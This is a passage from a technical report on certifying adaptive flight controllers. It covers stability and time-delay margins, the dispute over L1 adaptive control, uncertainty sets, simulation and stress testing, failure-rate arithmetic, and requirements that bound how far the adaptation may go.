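Ratings also depend on the pilot. Stepanyan and colleagues recommend using enough pilots to capture their differences, and expect airline and military pilots to behave differently with an adaptive controller. They think tests in a full-scale aircraft may be best, because a simulator would have to reproduce the delays, turbulence and structural flexing that can make pilot and controller work against each other. The scale is of little use for an autonomous drone, which has no pilot to give a rating.

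### Margins when the gains keep changing

Response measures describe what happened in a test but do not show how close the aircraft came to instability. Gain and phase margins show this for a loop with constant gains, but neither is easy to apply to an adaptive controller.

The proof for the worked example holds for any positive *b*. Doubling the loop's gain has the same effect as doubling *b*, so in theory the adaptive loop tolerates any increase in gain. But with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the intact aircraft becomes unstable when the learned gain k_x passes about −7.5. For aircraft with several state variables, Stepanyan and colleagues prove that the adaptive system's gain margin is at least that of its reference model, provided the matching conditions hold. They caution that this margin does not mean the same as in an ordinary loop, because the extra gain only changes the speed of adaptation.

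Engineers can instead freeze the learned gains and calculate the ordinary stability margins at that moment. When k_x is at its ideal value of −2.5, it can grow by a factor of three before the loop becomes unstable. If noise has pushed it to −6, the factor is only 1.25, or about 2 dB. Stepanyan and colleagues accept this method when adaptation has stopped or the gains have settled.

Stability margins calculated with the gains frozen can be wrong while the gains are still changing. Suppose an aircraft's nose swings up and down like a weight on a spring, and the gain sets the spring's stiffness. One full cycle takes 3.1 seconds at a high gain and 6.3 seconds at a low gain. With slight damping, the swinging dies out at either gain. But if the gain is high whenever the nose moves towards the centre and low whenever it moves away, the swinging can grow. Without damping, each swing would be twice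 as wide as the one before, and slight damping would only slow the growth. An engineer who froze the gain at any moment would still calculate a stable loop. An adaptation law might produce this pattern because it changes the gains in response to the motion.

### Time-delay margin

The usual substitute is the time-delay margin, the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate without becoming unstable. Engineers can measure it for any controller in simulation by inserting a delay between the controller and the actuators and lengthening it until the aircraft starts to go out of control.

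For a loop with fixed gains, the time-delay margin follows from the phase margin:

time-delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a signal goes once around the loop and returns at its original strength. It roughly measures how fast the controller reacts. With a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians), a loop tolerates 0.157 seconds of extra delay at a crossover of 5 radians per second, but only 0.052 seconds at 15 radians per second. Both loops meet the customary minimum of 45 degrees, but an extra delay of 0.1 seconds would make the faster one unstable.

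A suitable limit therefore depends on the aircraft. According to Hovakimyan, the AirSTAR aircraft rotates 4.26 times as fast as the full-size airliner it represents. Its designers required a delay margin of 100 milliseconds, which would correspond to 430 milliseconds on the airliner.

The test also needs a definition of "unstable", since an adaptive aircraft may oscillate badly before recovering. Stepanyan and colleagues suggest stopping when the response is twice as large as without the delay. They add that delays at different points in the loop can give quite different margins, and that comparisons between controllers should use the same simulation time step. The result may also depend on the command and the controller's initial gains. Because the test is run in simulation, the accuracy of its result is limited by the accuracy of the aircraft model.

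### What faster adaptation does to the margin

Yucelen and Haddad (2012) explain that controllers need high learning rates to learn quickly after sudden damage. In the wing-damage simulation, raising the adaptation gain from 50 to 200 cut the delay margin from 0.199 to 0.090 seconds. Nguyen and Boskovic, in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, approximate the adaptive system with a linear one and also find that a large adaptation gain can reduce the phase margin.

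In one simple case, engineers can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose the aircraft already responds like its reference model, and the only unknown is a constant disturbance *w*, such as a steady roll caused by a bent wing:

dx/dt = −a_m·x + u + w

When the command is zero, the controller subtracts its estimate ŵ of the disturbance, so u = −ŵ. The adaptation law is dŵ/dt = γ·x. These equations are linear, so the ordinary formulas for linear systems apply. For large γ, the delay margin is approximately a_m/γ, so it approaches zero as adaptation gets faster.

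L1 control addresses this problem. It compares the aircraft with a predictor, a model of it that runs in the flight computer, and updates ŵ from the difference. The correction then goes through the L1 filter. For a simple filter with bandwidth *k*, the control law becomes

du/dt = −k·(u + ŵ)

With a_m = 4 and k = 10, the delay margins are:

| Adaptation gain γ | Without predictor and filter | With predictor and filter |
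|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.084 s | 0.137 s |
| 200 | 0.020 s | 0.076 s |
| 20,000 | 0.0002 s | 0.156 s |

With the filter, the delay margin falls, then recovers and approaches π/(2k), or 0.157 seconds. Hovakimyan states a general theorem that, above a certain adaptation gain, the delay margin of an L1 controller stays above a positive number that engineers can calculate from a linear system. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) introduces the method with the phrase "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation", which is based on this result.

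The designer still has to choose between a fast response and tolerance of delay. With k = 30, the filter passes corrections three times as fast, but the limit on the delay margin drops to 0.052 seconds. In L1 control, the designer makes this choice by setting the filter instead of the adaptation gain.

The theorem also requires a known bound on the uncertainty. In the earlier example, dx/dt = a·x + u, *a* is unknown and *b* is known to be 1. With a_m = 4 and k = 10, the theorem's condition holds as long as *a* is between about −13 and 5. A wider range would require a faster filter, which would tolerate less delay. L1 control therefore provides a guarantee only after someone has decided how much the real aircraft could differ from the model.

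### The dispute over L1 control

Several well-known researchers in adaptive control rejected the claims made for L1. In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014) analysed a simple aircraft-like system in which the controller can measure every state variable. They found that adding L1's filter to a standard adaptive controller worsens the bounds on both performance and stability margin. They also warned that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical errors and make the controller less robust to dynamics the designers did not model.

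The table above does not refute them. It covers a single unknown disturbance and shows that the filter helps when the adaptation gain is very high. A designer could instead leave out the filter and keep the gain low.

A second criticism is that the adaptation contributes almost nothing. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, show this with a short calculation. For the aircraft dx/dt = a·x + u with a command of zero, the ideal control is u = −(a + a_m)·x. The L1 controller uses its learned gain k_x and the filter:

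du/dt = −k·(u − k_x·x)

Let d_x be the difference between k_x and the ideal gain. Using the equation for the aircraft to eliminate *a*, and then integrating, gives

u = −k·x − k·a_m·∫x dt + k·∫d_x·x dt

plus a constant that depends on the starting conditions. The first two terms form a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the oldest and most common designs. It reacts to the current error and to the accumulated error, and its gains, k and k·a_m, do not depend on the unknown *a*. An engineer could build it without any adaptation. All the learning is in the third term, and Ortega and Panteley prove that the product d_x·x goes to zero if the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller cannot stabilise the aircraft, the L1 controller cannot either.

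Ortega and Panteley's result covers aircraft with one control input, constant coefficients, a known control effect and fully measured motion. For such aircraft, the PI controller can be stable where the L1 theorem gives no guarantee. With k = 10 and no delay, it is stable for any *a* below 10, whereas the theorem guarantees stability only for *a* below about 5. They are not surprised that L1 control has worked in some applications, because PI controllers are known to be robust.

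Hovakimyan's research group published rebuttals to Ioannou and colleagues and to an earlier paper by Ortega and Panteley, and called the theoretical claims of both plainly wrong. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* acknowledges the relationship to PI control but draws a different conclusion. The integrator gain sets the balance between performance and robustness in a PI controller, whereas the filter sets it in the L1 version, so the L1 integrator can be as fast as the computer permits and can compensate for rapid changes. The group also describes the best choice of filter as an open question.

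Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014), in *Comparison of Architectures and Robustness*, concede that when the controllers adapt only to a disturbance, the system is linear and "adaptive" may be the wrong word. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2016) criticized that comparison.

The critics are right about the disturbance example. As γ grows, the L1 controller's response and delay margin become exactly those of the PI controller. The proof is less decisive for the seconds after damage, because it doesn't establish how quickly the third term disappears, and the term may never disappear if *a* keeps changing. The AirSTAR ratings don't settle the question either. The conventional baseline was also a PI design but had different gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation.

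If the critics are right, an L1 controller may be less novel but easier to approve. Engineers could calculate ordinary gain and phase margins for the equivalent PI controller. They would still need a model of the aircraft, because the stability of the loop depends on *a* even though the PI gains do not.

### Linear approximations for transients

Schwager's thesis, *Towards Verifiable Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Applications* (2005), starts from the problem that engineers lacked ways to verify an adaptive controller's specifications and were unsure even how to write them. It derives a linear system that approximates the adaptive aircraft's behaviour after the initial transients die out. The designer chooses the adaptation gains to give this system acceptable frequency and damping, both of which conventional flying-quality standards already use.

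In one example, Schwager designed for an oscillation with a damping ratio of about 0.5 and a frequency of about 5, well within the military specifications. The simulated aircraft was unstable with its ordinary controller, but with the adaptive one it closely followed the linear approximation after 80 seconds. In the first five seconds, which matter most after damage, the approximation predicted the character of the oscillation well but not its exact course. A more realistic simulation included a slow pitching motion that the approximation left out, which added an offset to the pitch rate.

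Other researchers have used similar approximations to obtain margins. *A process to obtain robustness metrics for adaptive flight controllers* (2009) describes running many random simulations of an adaptive controller and finding a linear controller that fits the results. That controller's gain and phase margins are then treated as the worst-case equivalent. In *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar adjust the adaptation gain during operation to keep an approximate phase margin above its requirement. These methods give engineers familiar numbers, but Stepanyan and colleagues thought the ones that estimate margins while adaptation continues needed more theoretical justification. In 2018 Nguyen still listed validating NASA's measures in simulation and flight as future work, and called the lack of practical stability analysis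 perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive systems.

### Measuring margins in flight

Stability margins measured on the real aircraft do not depend on a model. NASA developed a way to measure them for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. As Jacklin describes it, the flight computer added small elevator and rudder movements at selected frequencies, measured the size and delay of the loop's response at each frequency, and calculated the margins while the vehicle was flying. The results agreed well with the X-38's nonlinear simulation, and the method made the flight tests much more efficient. Jacklin suggests engineers might extend it to adaptive controllers.

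A requirement could then be that the measured margin must stay above 6 dB, and that the controller must stop adapting or switch to other gains if it does not. This would be particularly useful for a drone that is intact but poorly modelled, since its operators can repeat the measurement over many flights.

After sudden damage, the measurement may take too long. At 5 radians per second, one cycle lasts 1.26 seconds, so three cycles take almost four seconds. The AirSTAR designers considered the first two or three seconds decisive. The gains also have to stay nearly constant during the measurement, or the result will mix the responses of different controllers. The added movements might change the gains, because an adaptive controller learns from any motion it can measure. Engineers could pause the adaptation while they measure, but a damaged aircraft may need it most then.

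## Over what range of unknown aircraft behaviour must the criteria hold?

The crew of a damaged aircraft may not have the seconds it takes to measure its stability margins, so engineers have to do most of the checking before the flight, on simulated aircraft. Without one reliable model, they can declare an uncertainty set, a range of aircraft for which the response criteria must hold. The set might contain every aircraft whose ailerons have between 60% and 100% of their normal effect. Engineers then don't need to know which of these aircraft is the real one, only that the real one is in the set.

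### The range for a controller with fixed gains

With *a* = 1 and gains frozen at −2.5 and 2, the one-variable aircraft follows

dx/dt = (1 − 2.5·b)·x + 2·b·r

The loop is stable only if the bracket is negative. This gives the limit of 0.4 on *b* found earlier, an 80% loss from the intact value of 2.

Suppose the specification also requires *x* to settle within 20% of the command. It settles at 2·b/(2.5·b − 1) times the command. This factor reaches 1.2 when *b* has fallen to 1.2, so the same controller now tolerates a loss of only 40%. The tolerated range therefore depends on the requirement, and the two need to be stated together.

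With noise and delay, the adaptive controller has no such formula, but engineers can look for its limits by simulating the aircraft with different values of *b*.

### Growing a set until a requirement fails

Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, proposed a systematic way to do this, which works however the designers arrived at the controller. Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, applied it to an adaptive controller. The steps are:

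1. Choose the uncertain parameters, such as the effect of the elevators or the position of the centre of gravity. The nominal point is their values when nothing is wrong.
2. Write each requirement as a function that is negative when the aircraft meets it. For a structural limit, this could be the largest acceleration in the manoeuvre, in multiples of gravity, minus 2.5.
3. Draw a box around the nominal point, with longer sides for the parameters that are less certain.
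4. Enlarge the box in proportion until it touches a point where a requirement fails. This point is the critical parameter value.
5. Measure how far the box has grown. With one parameter, this is the distance from the nominal point to the critical value, called the parametric safety margin.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop with frozen gains is stable for *b* between 0.4 and about 6. Engineers who start from 2 and move outward equally in both directions would reach the limit at 0.4 first. The critical value is therefore 0.4, the margin is 1.6, and the largest set runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Because the set is symmetrical about 2, it leaves out the values between 3.6 and 6, which are also safe.

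Margins for single parameters can be misleading. Without the delay, the loop stays stable until *a* rises from 1 to 5 with *b* held at 2, or until *b* falls from 2 to 0.4 with *a* held at 1. But if both change together, the loop becomes unstable when each is only halfway to its limit, at *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.2. Matsutani and colleagues warn that the margin for a combination of parameters can be far smaller than the margin for any one of them.

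For a realistic aircraft, the requirement functions have no known formula, so each evaluation takes a simulated flight. A numerical search for the nearest failure could miss a small region of failures closer than the one it finds, so the resulting margin is an estimate.

*An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety in the Presence of Actuator Anomalies and Damage* (Matsutani, 2010) points out that the method also works for nonlinear systems that change over time, which makes it suitable for adaptive controllers. It can be used without specifying which gains are correct. But the outcome of a simulated flight can depend on the gains the controller starts with, so these belong among the uncertain parameters too. The study of the GTM-like aircraft did not vary the initial gains.

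### Results for a large transport aircraft

Matsutani and colleagues simulated an aircraft with the shape and aerodynamics of the C-5, a large military transport. They compared a fixed baseline controller with the same controller plus an adaptive correction. The aircraft needed enough control movement for steady flight, and it had to keep its acceleration within 2.5 times gravity and settle close to the commanded motion. Its accumulated tracking error had to stay below a set multiple of the baseline's error on the healthy aircraft.

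The table shows how far one parameter at a time could move before any of these requirements failed.

| Uncertainty | Baseline margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity moves forward or back, as a fraction of the wing's mean chord | 0.175 | 0.197 |
| Centre of gravity moves sideways, as a fraction of the wingspan | 0.0029 | 0.0069 |
| Both ailerons lose effect | 6.6% | 10% |
| One aileron loses effect | 14% | 20% |
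| Both elevators lose effect | 33% | 42% |
| One outboard engine loses effect | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Left elevator jams temporarily | 1.1 s | 2.1 s |

Adaptation also increased the margin for an upset in angle of attack by 4%, but it reduced the margin for time delay by 14%.

The improvement is fairly consistent, but a 10% loss of aileron effectiveness is a mild fault compared with losing part of a wing. The margins are small partly because the controllers usually exceeded the tracking error limit first, and a looser limit would have given larger margins. Matsutani and colleagues took the requirements as given and note that engineers can turn a requirement written only in words into several different functions. The comparison between the controllers is therefore more informative than the percentages.

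The engine figures are also hard to interpret. In another simulation, the adaptive controller met the requirements after the same engine lost 40% of its effectiveness. This does not fit a margin of 2.9%, unless it mattered that the failure began seven seconds after the pilot's command.

With one failed aileron, adaptation increased the overall margin but reduced the margin for the stability requirement. With the jammed elevator, the baseline controller failed on tracking first, whereas the adaptive controller reached its stability limit first. The overall margin alone does not show this change, although a stability failure is likely to be more dangerous than poor tracking.

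### A less favourable result on the Generic Transport Model

Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy, in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety*, applied the same method to NASA's Generic Transport Model (GTM), a small, dynamically scaled airliner. Its simulation has 278 state variables and includes sensor noise, engine behaviour and radio delays. Pilots had already approved the baseline controller. The nine requirements covered structural load, four kinds of command tracking, the safe flight envelope, rapid oscillation, and how closely the aircraft's pitch and yaw rates followed a reference.

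For control surfaces, the scale ran from 1 for full effect, through 0 for none, to −1 for a surface jammed at full deflection, so the largest possible margin was 2. With a failing left aileron, the smallest margin for the baseline was 1.21, which means the baseline met every requirement even with the aileron jammed at a fifth of its travel.

The adaptive controller's margins for this aileron were 45% to 84% smaller, depending on the requirement. Based on the published figures, its roll tracking failed once the aileron had lost about 28% of its effectiveness. At a 95% loss, the aircraft became unstable too abruptly for a pilot to react.

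Crespo and colleagues made the aircraft's roll damping and pitch stability worse together, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline controller first failed a requirement at 0.70, for rapid oscillation, and failed the others gradually after that. The adaptive controller met all nine requirements up to about 0.88, then failed almost all of them at once. It tolerated a larger range, but without the gradual deterioration that might warn a pilot. A specification could require both a minimum range and a limit on how quickly the response may worsen near the edge.

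A single simulation can give a quite different impression. In *Design of a Model Reference Adaptive Controller for an Unmanned Air Vehicle*, Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy simulated the GTM with half its normal elevator effectiveness and severely reduced pitch stability and roll damping. The adaptive controller stabilised the aircraft in pitch, which the baseline controller could not do, and tracked roll commands much better. Someone who had seen only this case would probably have chosen the adaptive controller.

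In the wider comparison, Crespo and colleagues call the adaptive part "overly aggressive" and warn against tuning a controller to isolated cases. Their result is therefore evidence against that aggressive tuning, and slower adaptation might have done better. Designers can also use the margins to choose the tuning, as Crespo, Kenny and Giesy propose in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*.

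### Searching for the assumptions behind a proof

Simulation can only test individual aircraft from the set, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari uses a computer to look for such proofs. The computer cannot search every possible proof, so Tiwari fixes the form of the assumption, the guarantee and the Lyapunov function, and leaves some of their numbers open. The program QEPCAD then looks for numbers that make the proof work for every value of the remaining variables.

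Tiwari applied this to a direct adaptive controller with a neural network. It has a PI part, and the network is supposed to cancel the effect of the damage. For rotation about one axis, let *e* be the tracking error, *s* the accumulated error, and *w* the difference between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage. Then

de/dt = −k_p·e − k_i·s + w

ds/dt = e

where k_p and k_i are the fixed gains of the PI part. The Lyapunov function has the form V = e² + m·s², with *m* left open. It changes at the rate

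dV/dt = −2·k_p·e² + 2·e·w + 2·(m − k_i)·e·s

The last term disappears if *m* equals k_i. With k_p = 5 and k_i = 10, and *w* between −1 and 1, V then falls by more than 8 per second whenever *e* is outside the range from −1 to 1. Because V cannot become negative, the error must return to that range. If the error starts at 3 with no accumulated error, V starts at 9, so the error returns in less than 1.2 seconds.

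QEPCAD returned *m* = 10 and limits of 1 on both w² and e². This value of *m* matches the rounded gains used here. The gains that Tiwari lists would require an *m* of 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw, but the argument works for all three.

The proof holds for any damage and any network weights, as long as *w* stays within its limit. If the network has learned nothing and outputs zero, *w* is the effect of the damage with its sign reversed. The proof therefore also covers an ordinary PI controller, provided the damage is mild enough to keep *w* within its limit. The proof's weakness is that it establishes how accurate the network has to be, but not that the network will learn to be that accurate.

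Tiwari also tried to prove that, with no limit on *w*, the error always falls below a fixed multiple of *w* in finite time. QEPCAD found no numbers that worked, because V can fall arbitrarily slowly. Tiwari could prove only a weaker version, in which the error may approach that level without reaching it.

Another proof did include the learning, but it assumed that the damage and the network's basis functions stay constant, which Tiwari calls a strong assumption. Basis functions are the signals the network multiplies by its weights, and they normally change as the aircraft moves.

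Tiwari analysed recursive least squares, which some indirect controllers use to estimate the aircraft's parameters, and constructed measurements that gave it almost no information about them. Even with 0.1% random variation added, the estimate was 10% wrong after 10,000 measurements. The controller model he was analysing produced data very close to this bad case. Multiplying the data by a large factor before the calculation improved convergence.

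Attempting a proof is useful even if it may not succeed, because engineers have to write down conditions on the damage and the data that a simulation can satisfy or violate without anyone noticing. But Tiwari reports that automated tools sometimes cannot handle even five variables, so a proof for anything like the GTM simulation would require a much simpler model.

### Sampling the range

*Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (2012) describes testing as sufficient for simple systems that behave almost linearly and rely on people to handle unusual conditions. An adaptive controller for damaged aircraft does neither, so the choice of test cases matters much more.

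The number of runs in a full grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. With five values per parameter, three parameters need 5³ = 125 runs and eleven need almost 49 million.

In a Monte Carlo test, engineers draw the parameter values at random instead. As with the guided bombs, if about 300 independent runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such cases fail. They need the same number of runs for three parameters as for eleven. But the 1% refers to the distribution they sampled, and a dangerous combination that makes up a thousandth of it would probably not appear in 300 runs.

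Engineers can also test a chosen subset of the combinations. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a 2001 research version of the neural-network controller from NASA's F-15 programme. They varied 11 controller parameters, divided each range into five parts, and chose 487 runs that together included every combination of parts for any three parameters.

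Slightly over half the runs failed because the calculation produced a value that was not a number. A learning algorithm linked the failures to a high gain in the roll controller, but they also occurred at low gains. They disappeared when the team removed the neural networks. The team analysed the roll network's code separately and found that it passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting the value fixed the problem.

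This was an efficient way to find a serious fault that might otherwise have reached an aircraft. However, Thompson and colleagues varied the controller and not the aircraft, so their runs do not show what aircraft damage the controller could tolerate. They also state that such simulation cannot guarantee safety.

### Searching for failures on purpose

If failures are rare, most random runs reveal little about them. A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. RASCLE, the NASA tool described earlier, changes the parameters in the direction that reduces stability fastest. This works well if stability declines steadily towards the failure, but less well if the failure is abrupt and lies in a small region that looks safe, as with the adaptive controller on the GTM.

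Some failures depend on the order of events. A gust may be harmless by itself but dangerous just after the controller has learned from an unusual manoeuvre. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences with a learning algorithm that chooses the disturbance at each step of a simulation. The algorithm receives a higher reward for getting closer to a failure and for using likely disturbances, so it tends to find plausible failures first.

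*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that adaptive stress testing has shown promise in finding rare faults in flight management systems, the computers that handle navigation and flight planning. "Adaptive" describes the testing, not the software under test. The method could be useful for adaptive controllers, whose behaviour also depends on the order of events.

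A directed search makes it harder to estimate how often failures occur. Finding ten failures in a thousand runs does not mean the failure rate is 1%, because the search favours cases that are likely to fail. If it finds none, it may still have missed some by searching in the wrong places. Engineers can use the failures it finds to improve the design, but they need random sampling or a proof to support a claim about the cases they did not run.

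### How much testing would be enough?

The three billion failure-free hours needed to support an airliner's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours follow from a short calculation. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To reject a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

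If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a century to reach three billion hours.

Simulation could be much faster. At a thousand times real speed on 10,000 processors, three billion hours would take less than two weeks. The larger problem is that the result depends on how likely each kind of aircraft is in the simulation.

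The controller with frozen gains shows how sensitive such a result can be. It becomes unstable when *b* falls below 0.4. If engineers describe their uncertainty about *b* with a normal distribution that has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about one aircraft in 30,000 is unstable. If the standard deviation is 0.25, about one in 13 billion is unstable. Measurements of a few dozen aircraft could not reliably establish the shape of the distribution so far from its mean.

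If a controller matters only after damage, engineers might not need to show that its learning fails less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose severe damage occurs once in ten million flight hours. The controller could then fail in one damaged aircraft out of a hundred without exceeding one catastrophe per billion hours. About 300 successful runs would support that failure rate, if the simulated damage matched real damage in kind and frequency. Engineers would still have to show that the controller causes no more than one catastrophe per billion hours in healthy aircraft.

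### Can anyone state a useful assumption about damage?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide first what may vary. Rushby agrees that certification is conceptually a standard problem once assumptions about the damage are stated, but he considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions. He concludes that engineers may as well assume the aircraft is undamaged.

The objection is strong if the assumption has to describe the damage itself. "The loss of any part of any one control surface" is imprecise because it includes both a clean break and a loose piece flapping in the wind. It also excludes a collision that damages two surfaces. A longer list would have the same problems as a gain schedule for every fault.

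A designer can define the range by the effects of damage rather than its causes. For example, the requirement could apply as long as each control surface keeps at least 60% of its effectiveness and the centre of gravity moves by no more than a stated distance. The two studies by Crespo, Matsutani and their colleagues define their uncertainties this way. Different kinds of damage with the same effect then need only one test. Models such as those Stepanyan and colleagues built for lost wing tips can show which damage falls within the limits.

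This does not fully cover the flapping piece, which changes the forces repeatedly in a way that a constant loss of control effectiveness cannot represent. The set would need limits on how quickly the parameters may change and terms for new effects, such as rolling whenever the aircraft pitches. With enough of these additions, the set becomes difficult to test and may include aircraft that could never exist.

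Engineers can also wait until they have a controller before setting the range. They then find the largest range over which it meets the requirements and publish that as its limit. The authority can then decide whether the range is large enough. It could, for example, require the adaptive controller to cover at least everything the conventional one covers. The aggressive GTM controller would have failed this test, even though it rescued the aircraft in the example with weakened elevators.

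Physical limits also help to decide how large a range is worth requiring. In the worked example, the surface can deflect by at most 3, so no controller can hold a command of 1 once *b* is below a third. The fixed controller stays within 20% of the command until *b* falls to 1.2. Adaptation could therefore lower the bottom of the useful range from 1.2 to a third at most, and there is no point in requiring the controller to handle lower values.

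For an intact but poorly modelled drone, engineers can base the range on measurements. Palframan (2016) used mathematical models and flight-test data to set the uncertainties for the Telemaster, a small fixed-wing drone, before analysing several fixed controllers. According to Palframan, the main difficulty is making the uncertainty set represent the real aircraft without being too conservative, while keeping the calculation manageable. If the set is unnecessarily large, engineers may reject a good controller because it fails on behaviour the real aircraft does not have.

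Rushby's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for drones like these, and for faults whose effects engineers can measure or model. For severe structural damage, a designer can still state a range and test the controller throughout it, but has little evidence about how often real damage would fall within that range. Rushby suggests making an assumption about the controller instead of the damage. If the controller adapts only slightly, its conventional part may be able to guarantee stability.

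## Can requirements limit the adaptation instead of predicting it?

Designers can limit how far a controller adapts, even though they cannot control what damage the aircraft will suffer. Wilkinson and colleagues base their approach to certification on this. Their requirements state when adaptation may run, how far each learned parameter may move, and what the system does if a parameter leaves its range. Engineers then have to verify the controller only within those limits, rather than predict what it will have learned by the time of an emergency.

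### What a limit on one gain implies

In the worked example, *a* is 1, a_m is 4 and the ideal feedback gain k_x is −5/b. Suppose a requirement limits the magnitude of k_x to 6. The controller can then match the desired response only if *b* is at least 0.83. It can stabilise the aircraft only if 1 − 6·b is negative, so *b* must exceed 0.17.

Since *b* is 2 on the intact aircraft, the controller could restore the full response after the aircraft loses up to 58% of its control effect, and keep it stable after a loss of almost 92%. The fixed controller becomes unstable after an 80% loss. The limit on learning implies the range of aircraft the controller can handle, and an authority can check the calculation without simulating a learning history.

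However, the figures show only what the controller could achieve. A gain that is allowed to reach −6 might also drift to −0.7, which is too weak for a damaged aircraft. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on how weak the gain can get, for example by keeping k_x between −6 and −1.5. For any *b* of at least 0.83, 1 + b·k_x is then −0.25 or lower. With no command and no delay, a disturbance shrinks by at least 63% every four seconds, whatever the controller has learned and however quickly its gains change.

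With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, every constant gain in this range keeps the control loop stable for *b* between 0.83 and about 2.5. Gains that keep changing need a separate analysis, and so do aircraft with several state variables, where switching between two gains that are each stable when held constant can make an oscillation grow.

The earlier stability proof can still hold with the limits in place. When k_x reaches −6 and the adaptation law would push it further, the software holds it there. This adds a term to the rate of change of V, but the term is never positive as long as the ideal gain is inside the limits. If *b* is below 0.83, the ideal gain is outside them and the proof no longer applies.

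Choosing the limits takes some knowledge of the aircraft. If the aircraft doubles its speed, *b* rises from 2 to about 8, and a gain of −6 makes the delayed loop unstable. The limit would have to shrink to about 1.5 in magnitude, so the limits need their own schedule. The X-15's adaptive controller also had a maximum gain, and its gain was at that maximum when the aircraft descended into thicker air and broke up.

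### Five safety objectives as requirements

Wilkinson and colleagues set out five safety objectives for an adaptive flight controller and list techniques for meeting them, but give no numerical thresholds. The table gives a sample requirement for each objective, using the one-variable aircraft and invented numbers.

| Objective | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Show stability and convergence during development | For every *b* from 0.83 to 2.5, starting from the gains for the intact aircraft, the tracking error falls below 5% of a constant command within 10 seconds and stays there for two minutes |
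| Maintain both in operation | k_x stays between −6 and −1.5. If it is at a limit for 2 seconds while the error exceeds 20% of the command, learning stops and a stated fallback begins within 0.1 seconds |
| Let the adaptive part control only when appropriate | Learned gains take effect within half a second in at least 99% of simulated faults, and no more than once per 100,000 flight hours without a fault |
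| Avoid harmful transients when it switches on or off | The change of gains alters the control signal by no more than 0.5 per second |
| Avoid learning from noise | With no command and sensor noise of 0.05 (root-mean-square), k_x changes by no more than 0.5 in an hour |

For the first objective, Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to state the assumptions behind a stability proof, such as linear dynamics, and the maximum time allowed for convergence. Without a time limit, no test could show that the controller had failed to meet the convergence requirement. They also want a run-time monitor for each assumption, a separate function that raises an alarm in flight if the assumption no longer holds. The proof in the worked example assumes that the control surface can move as far as the controller commands, so one monitor would check whether the surface has reached its stop.

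For the second, they suggest limiting the inputs as well as the learned values, and checking that the software still has enough computing time. The fallback needs as much thought as the alarm. The controller could hold the gain at its limit and carry on, freeze all its gains, or return to the gains for the intact aircraft, but each of these is wrong in some circumstances.

The third requirement covers both missed faults and false alarms. About 300 simulated faults without a miss would support the 99% figure. To test for false alarms, an operator could run the monitor on ordinary flights without connecting it to the controls, and would need about 300,000 flight hours without a false alarm.

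Switching between the fixed and learned gains causes a transient because they call for different deflections, such as the 0.75 and 1.5 in the earlier example of an aircraft that loses half its control effect. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a fader that blends one into the other. At the permitted rate, the fade takes 1.5 seconds, which is at least half of the two or three seconds that the AirSTAR designers considered decisive after a failure. A stricter limit on the transient would further delay the correction from the learned gains.

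They also suggest letting the adaptive part learn before it takes control, so that nobody has to shake the aircraft to train it. This does not work with the direct adaptation law from the worked example. If *b* halves while the fixed controller is flying, a constant command of 1 leaves a steady error of a third. The learned gains don't affect that error, so the law keeps changing them, and k_x reaches −6 in about eight seconds. An indirect design suits this better because it can estimate *a* and *b* whichever controller is flying, provided the aircraft moves enough.

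One technique for handling noise is a dead band, which stops learning while the error is small. With an adaptation gain of 1 and no dead band, the noise in the table would move k_x by about 9 in an hour. A dead band of 0.15 reduces this to about 0.3. However, if the aircraft lost a third of its control effectiveness during a constant command, the error would also stay inside the dead band, and the controller would not adapt to the loss.

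### Monitors and the Simplex architecture

Jacklin sees only two ways to proceed if nobody can prove that an adaptive controller is reliable in every condition and failure. Developers can require less of the controller, which makes verification easier, or they can add tools that keep assessing it in flight. The Confidence Tool from the F-15 programme is one such tool. Its statistical model was meant for networks that had finished learning, and was later extended to ones that learn in flight. A requirement would have to set the confidence value that triggers the fallback, and call for evidence of how often bad learning still scores above it.

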